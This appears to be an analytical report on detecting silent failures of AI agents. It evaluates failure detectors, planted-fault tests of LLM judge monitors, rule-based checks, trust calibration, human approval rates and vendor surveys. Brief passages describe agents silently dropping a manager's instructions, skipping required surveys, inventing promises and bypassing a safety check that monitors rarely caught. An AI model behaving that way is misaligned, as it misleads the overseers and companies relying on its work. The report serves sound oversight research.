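Some detectors learn from examples what a failed run looks like. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, an IBM study, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on traces from two multi-agent systems, one for stock-market questions and one for research and writing. The paper reports 4,275 traces from the first system and 894 from the second, although its counts of normal and anomalous stock-market traces add up to 4,725. The detectors used 16 features, such as the number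 of steps, the tokens used and the time taken. The best detector, which used a standard method called XGBoost, was 98% accurate on the stock-market traces and 95% accurate on the others.

Accuracy is the share of traces that a detector classifies correctly, and it is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. In IBM's data, 62% of the stock-market traces and 64% of the others were anomalous, so the test is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on an agent that usually works. One can use the paper's precision and recall figures to calculate how the XGBoost detectors would perform if only 1% of runs were anomalous.

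| System | Accuracy | Anomalies caught | Normal test runs wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that would be real at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 98.0% | 97.0% | 1 of 271 | 73% |
| Research and writing | 94.8% | 98.8% | 6 of 49 | 8% |

The last column is rough because it depends on so few false alarms, but it shows that two detectors with similar accuracy could be very different to work with. With the second, staff would investigate about twelve false alarms for every real alarm.

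The labels are also a problem. A trace counted as anomalous if the agents left the path that experts expected, used any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. A recorded error is not a silent failure, and a detector that counts tool calls can partly identify the runs that repeated one. Missing details in the final answer did not count as anomalies. The run in the invoice case would probably have counted as normal, because it used the expected agents and tools in the expected order. Most of the anomalies the detectors missed were similar short runs that went slightly off course without repeating a step or recording an error.

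### A persona-drift detector

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, May 2026) presents a detector meant to catch programming agents that gradually forget a user's rules. The detector compares each prompt the user writes with example sentences describing good and bad behaviour. The drift score is the similarity to the good examples minus the similarity to the bad ones.

Wang reports an AUC of 0.92, meaning that the detector has a 92% chance of ranking a random bad prompt below a random good one (guessing would give 50%). Wang wrote the 100 test prompts by hand. After an earlier version misclassified some of them, Wang reworded ten and added them to the examples of bad behaviour, which raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the same prompts. Wang acknowledges that this figure does not show how well the detector generalises. The abstract also gives an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but in the paper's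 description of that test, Wang says the results will come later.

The larger problem is that the detector scores only what the user writes, so the score does not change if the agent drops half of a clear instruction from the manager. Wang also tested whether the detector's alerts improved the behaviour of six models, using 20 prompts for each. The average behaviour score rose from 0.83 to 0.84, which was not statistically significant. The models did get better at not inventing earlier agreements, but this was one of four measures tested, so the improvement could be due to chance.

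### Testing monitors with known faults

A company can find out what its monitors miss by planting faults. It takes a correct run, changes one step to introduce an error, and gives the monitor both versions. The monitor's paired discrimination is the share of faulty versions it flags minus the share of matching correct versions it flags, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

Mohammadi tested judges this way on a simulated refund desk. When a judge received only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories that did not affect the reply. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply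 itself, catching one invented promise all 8 times and three others only once in 42 attempts.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in runs of agents that work with simulated patient records. Across six LLM judges, paired discrimination averaged about zero when the judges were given only the final answer and 0.75 when they were given the full run. Giving judges the data returned by the records system helped a great deal. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it made judges worse at detecting misreported values. If 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

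In the invoice case, the company could copy 100 handoffs that include the manager's condition, delete the condition from the copies, and test whether a judge that also has the manager's instruction can tell the copies from the originals.

Planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi's judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases of an agent stopping too early, but only 6 of 13 that occurred when a model was controlling the agent. *AgentCheck* (2026) cautions that passing such a test is evidence only about the faults tested. Some faults are also hard to see in any single trace. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), even a leading model rarely detected that an agent had bypassed a safety check.

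The monitor may also be faulty. Wu added a model to review the previous day's output, and it found a real fabrication. But it also reported that a text had been cut short when the model had only been given a sample. The follow-up study, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), puts a fixed filter in front of the judge model, requires the judge to support its findings with evidence, and tests the whole monitor through deliberate sabotage.

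### Checking against other records

A program could compare every payment with the warehouse's delivery records each night. It would find the $4,800 payment the next morning, without a baseline or a judge. It would also flag payments for deliveries that the warehouse forgot to record, so a person would still have to check each one.

Dubey compared simple checks of this kind with a statistical monitor on the same runs. One check recalculated the agent's total from the figures its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had designed the checks after studying failures in those runs, but they still caught 93% of failures in 120 new runs, again with no false alarms.

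These checks used the tools' own results, so they would miss a wrong but plausible figure from a tool. Catching that error requires a separate source, such as the warehouse records, and many decisions don't have one.

A check that runs before the agent finishes can also help repair the work. Dubey returned failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check it had failed. This fixed 45% of them, compared with 16% for simply trying again. Returning to an earlier step would not help if the agent had already made a payment.

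### Fixed rules as prevention

If a step must always happen, the company can build it into ordinary software instead of relying on a model to do it. For example, a program can send a survey after every customer call, and a payment tool can block payment for goods that have no delivery note.

In Ghafouri's results, the benchmark's original scoring program approved all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, while a stricter rule-based checker caught every one. The checker caught none of the 60 wrong medical codes, but a majority of the judges caught each one. Across all faults, the checker caught 71%, the majority of judges 87%, and the two together 97%.

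A rule can also be too strict. Mohammadi wrote one that required tool calls in a fixed order. It caught all 50 planted cases of a wrong tool call and flagged no scripted correct runs. But when a real model drove the agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had accepted, and would have stopped them if it had been used to block live work.

The table compares the costs in the invoice case, assuming 1,000 cases a day and six minutes for a person to check one.

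| Method | When it could catch the problem | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old instructions | Before the new model goes live | Storing the instructions and comparing the handoffs |
| Rule in the payment tool | Before the payment | Valid payments without a note have to wait; if there are 20 a day, they take two hours of staff time |
| Judge that sees the instruction and the handoff | Before the payment, if the payment waits for the judge | A model call for every handoff; a 5% false-flag rate means up to 50 false flags a day, or five hours of staff time |
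| Match with warehouse records | The next morning | A link to the records, and recovering the money |
| Random audit of 50 cases a day | After the payment, with a 5% chance of checking it | Five hours of staff time a day |

For a condition that applies to every purchase of goods, the rule is probably the best choice because it acts before payment and costs little to run. It would not help with a condition that a manager sets for a single dispute, such as waiting until a colleague has inspected the parts. Catching the loss of such a condition before payment requires comparing the handoff with the manager's own words.

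## What failures do to trust, and how much trust is warranted

No company can check everything its AI agents do, so it has to rely on some work it hasn't checked. Trust is an attitude, such as a manager's belief that an assistant agent passes on any conditions when it hands a task to another agent. Reliance is behaviour, such as when the manager lets the agents pay a supplier without reading the handoff. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it does its job.

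*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. The two can differ. A manager may rely on an agent they distrust at the end of a busy month, or approve every payment personally despite trusting the agent because an auditor insists. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

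Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) takes this definition from the human-factors researchers Lee and See. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) also requires that the system's trustworthiness be the cause of the trust. Suppose the manager in the invoice case trusted the assistant agent because its confirmations were prompt and well written. That trust happened to be about right while the old model was copying conditions reliably. After the switch, the agent became less trustworthy, but the manager's trust did not change because the confirmations looked as good as before.

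Trust also has to be calibrated for each task. The same agent might deserve nearly complete trust when it reads the total on an invoice and very little when it summarises an instruction. *From Process to Evidence* measures whether people rely on a system appropriately using two rates: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A reviewer who approves everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

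### A loss that nobody sees

Suppose an agent saves $20 of staff time on each task, and each error costs $1,000. If p is the error rate, the average gain per task is $20 − $1,000p, so the company breaks even at an error rate of 2%.

| Error rate | Saving on 1,000 tasks | Cost of errors | Net result | Gain or loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 gain | +$10 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 | None | $0 |
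| 3% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 loss | −$10 |

If the errors are silent, the company sees only the second column, which is the same in every row. An agent's error rate could drift from 1% to 3%, turning a $10 gain per task into a $10 loss, while its reported savings stayed at $20,000. Detecting only some of the errors can also mislead the company. If it detects half of them, an agent with a 3% error rate appears to have a 1.5% rate, and the company calculates a gain of $5 per task.

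Finding the true error rate requires an audit. By the formula given earlier, telling 1% from 3% takes about 765 checked cases in each period, or 15 days at 50 cases a day. Checking whether the agent is at least breaking even takes fewer. An agent with a 2% error rate has only about a 5% chance of getting 150 randomly chosen tasks all right, so 150 careful checks without an error are fairly good evidence that the agent is at least breaking even. If errors are usually silent, 150 payments without a complaint are almost no evidence. The checks are also weak evidence of how the agent will perform after its next change of model.

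### Salesforce and Vivint

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that executives at the software company Salesforce had lost some of their trust in language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said everyone there had been more confident in the models a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, she said the main reasons were the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore some instructions. Salesforce was adding more rule-based automation to Agentforce, its product for building agents.

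*"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025), Wallstreetcn's summary of the report, reports that Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said models begin to omit instructions when they receive more than eight. Salesforce's most sophisticated customers had also found that agents lost track of their task when a user changed the subject. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, an interview on Salesforce's engineering site, Mui gives the example of a home builder's agent helping someone fill in a form. If the person asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may never return to the form.

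The home-security company Vivint used Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers. It instructed the agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes did not send one. Wallstreetcn gives no cause. Vivint and Salesforce then set up "deterministic triggers", fixed rules that send the survey every time.

The missing surveys may also have distorted Vivint's view of how well the agent performs. Salesforce's *Agentforce helps Vivint deliver seamless customer service day and night* describes the agent's chat service as one of Vivint's best channels for customer satisfaction. If that claim is based on the same surveys, and the agent skipped more of them after conversations that went badly, measured satisfaction would be too high. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a company should be wary of judging an agent by feedback that the agent collects.

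Salesforce objected to The Information's framing of the story. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, that the strategy was about gaining control over how agents operate and had nothing to do with losing trust in the models. He also said that 90% consistency "is not okay" in financial services or healthcare. A spokesperson told Harikrishnan (2025), in *Salesforce Refines Agentforce Strategy as Enterprise AI Moves From Experimentation to Scale*, that language models "can't run your business by themselves". According to the company, Parulekar had been talking about customers moving from experiments to everyday use. Salesforce's year-end essay, *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025), called the fixed rules a step forward for AI.

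The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about whether to call them a loss of trust. Salesforce executives had come to trust models less with steps that must happen the same way every time, and the company moved some of those steps to ordinary software. But reliance on its agents grew. *Salesforce Says Agentforce Adoption Is Accelerating* (Willing, 2026) reports Salesforce's own figure that the average number of active agents per customer organisation nearly tripled in a year. Agentforce's annual revenue rose from over $500 million in December 2025 to about $1.2 billion by August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*.

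This looks like better calibration, because trust fell for one kind of task and not for everything. But none of these accounts gives an error rate, so they cannot show whether the new level of trust is right. Salesforce sells the agents and the rules, so it has an interest in presenting the combination as the answer. The reaction to the story suggests that people started with very different levels of trust. In a follow-up, The Information reported that business readers saw further evidence of overselling, while many software engineers asked why it was news.

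### Whether human approval is a safeguard

Companies often require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. This helps only if the person looks at each request and can recognise a bad one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly, makes both less likely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most detailed current figures. The post explains why the company replaced most approval prompts in its programming agent with an automated check. Users had approved 97% of the prompts. That alone does not show that they were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless and a diligent reviewer might have approved just as many. Their settings are more informative. Of the active users, 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can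 do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a bad request. Through a research firm, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

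The drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if approval becomes routine, though part of it may have occurred because the testers who had already seen 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on a company's live systems, so 13.6% could be too low for ordinary work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

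Anthropic was making the case for its own feature, and its post omits one of the two rates that matter, how often the automated check blocks harmless commands. The nearest figure comes from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, but that does not show how many of the blocks were correct. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those using the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

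A reviewer with a catch rate like the testers' would not make the agent in the break-even example profitable. At a 3% error rate, errors cost an average of $30 a task. Catching 13.6% of them would save about $4, so the company would still lose about $6 a task before paying the reviewer. Even an unpaid reviewer would have to catch at least a third of the errors for the company to break even. Invoice reviewers may do better or worse than programmers, so the company would need to measure their catch rate before counting them as a safeguard. It could do this as Anthropic did, by planting a few harmless fakes.

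As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its actions in advance but keep monitoring it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This may work well for a programmer who is watching the screen, but it offers no protection against a silent failure, because nothing prompts the person to intervene.

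Approval could work better if it were rarer and more demanding. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans presented to them for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A rejected plan may only mean that the user preferred another approach, so the 39% does not measure how often people catch errors, but it does suggest that they read plans. Designers can also ask people to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which "cognitive forcing" of this kind reduced overreliance but lowered participants' ratings of the system. The same paper warns against checks that only confirm that an answer is plausible. A manager who approves "$4,800, within the limit" is making such a check.

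### What the vendor surveys measured

In a widely quoted survey, Sinch, which sells a platform for customer communications, looked at how often companies withdraw AI agents. Its *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of enterprises have rolled back or shut down an agent that communicates with customers, but this figure covers only companies that had such an agent in use. According to MarTech's *Bad AI customer agent bots are a growing brand risk*, Sinch surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries, and 62% of them worked at such companies. The 74% therefore amounts to about 46% of the whole sample.

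Sinch asked whether a company had ever rolled back an agent because of a governance failure, so a company that once withdrew one of its 30 agents for an afternoon would count the same as a company that abandoned its only agent. Sinch also writes that 16% of rollbacks "can't be fully diagnosed" because there is no audit trail. But in its chart, lack of auditability accounts for 16.8% of all answers, including those from companies with no rollback, which works out to about 23% of rollbacks.

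The rate was 81% among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch says these companies notice failures that others miss, and its product chief, Daniel Morris, gave the same explanation to TechRadar in *The most advanced organizations aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner*. But he argued to MarTech that the most mature teams would roll back less if governance were the fix. These explanations conflict on whether the 81% is a sign that the safeguards work.

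The survey does not show which is right. Suppose 90% of companies in both groups have had an agent fail badly enough to justify a rollback. If the mature companies notice 90% of these failures and the others notice 80%, their rollback rates will be 81% and 72% even if their agents work equally well. Mature companies may also run more agents, or may have built their safeguards after an earlier rollback. Companies also judged for themselves whether they were "fully mature", and self-assessment was a poor guide elsewhere in the survey. Of the companies that felt confident about their readiness, 75% had rolled back an agent, almost the same as the overall rate.

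Arkose Labs (2026), which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 business leaders responsible for security, fraud, identity and AI. Of these, 97% expected a serious security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within 12 months, and 49% expected one within six. These forecasts include attacks by other people's agents. The survey took place in February 2026, so the 12 months are not yet over. Arkose could test the forecasts by asking the same people what happened.

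A more useful result for delegation is that only 26% of respondents were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Arkose's own summary, *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident* (Stevenson), gives a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, which covers chance variation in a random sample but not the possibility that people who worry about agents were more willing to answer. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites the Arkose figures alongside a research note that combines several vendor-sponsored surveys, and advises caution about the note because the surveys used different methods.

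Analyst firms, which do not sell agents or safeguards, have reported similar findings, though they measured different things. Futurum Group's *Has Agentic AI in Customer Service Finally Delivered on Its Promise?* describes a 2026 survey of 820 decision-makers in which 55% of organisations named reliability and hallucination as a top challenge. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* compares Sinch's result with a 2025 Gartner analysis, which suggested that companies were retreating from AI customer service and rehiring people. Both support the view that reliability is a common worry, but neither gives a failure rate, and no survey can count failures that respondents never noticed.

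### After a failure comes to light

Whether companies keep using agents after a failure is easier to observe than whether they trust them again. Vivint kept its agent after the missing surveys and is extending it to phone calls, which make up 80% of its contact with customers. According to TechRadar, 98% of Sinch's respondents planned to increase their spending on AI in 2026, although most of those with agents in use had rolled one back. Starbucks dropped its inventory counter. None of this shows whether trust recovered, because a company may keep an agent that would be expensive to replace, or drop one because its strategy has changed. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask the same people how much they trusted the system before a failure was disclosed, just after the disclosure and some months later, and compare their answers with the system's actual error rate.

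People who trusted an agent too much before it failed should trust it less afterwards, so a full recovery of trust is not always desirable. But *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites research suggesting that lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid a system altogether instead of judging it better. A general warning that an agent can make mistakes doesn't help them identify which answers to check.

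A disclosure is more useful when it is specific. When Anthropic explained its April 2026 faults, customers who used only the API could see that they were unaffected and had no new reason for distrust. Disclosure puts companies that look hard for their own failures at a disadvantage, because they will have more to report than competitors that do not look. A customer comparing two vendors should therefore ask how each one searches for errors before comparing how many each has found.

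A repair can also restore trust in just one part of a system. If Vivint finds that the number of surveys sent matches the number of conversations, it has good reason to trust the survey trigger. The match would not show whether the agent follows its other instructions.
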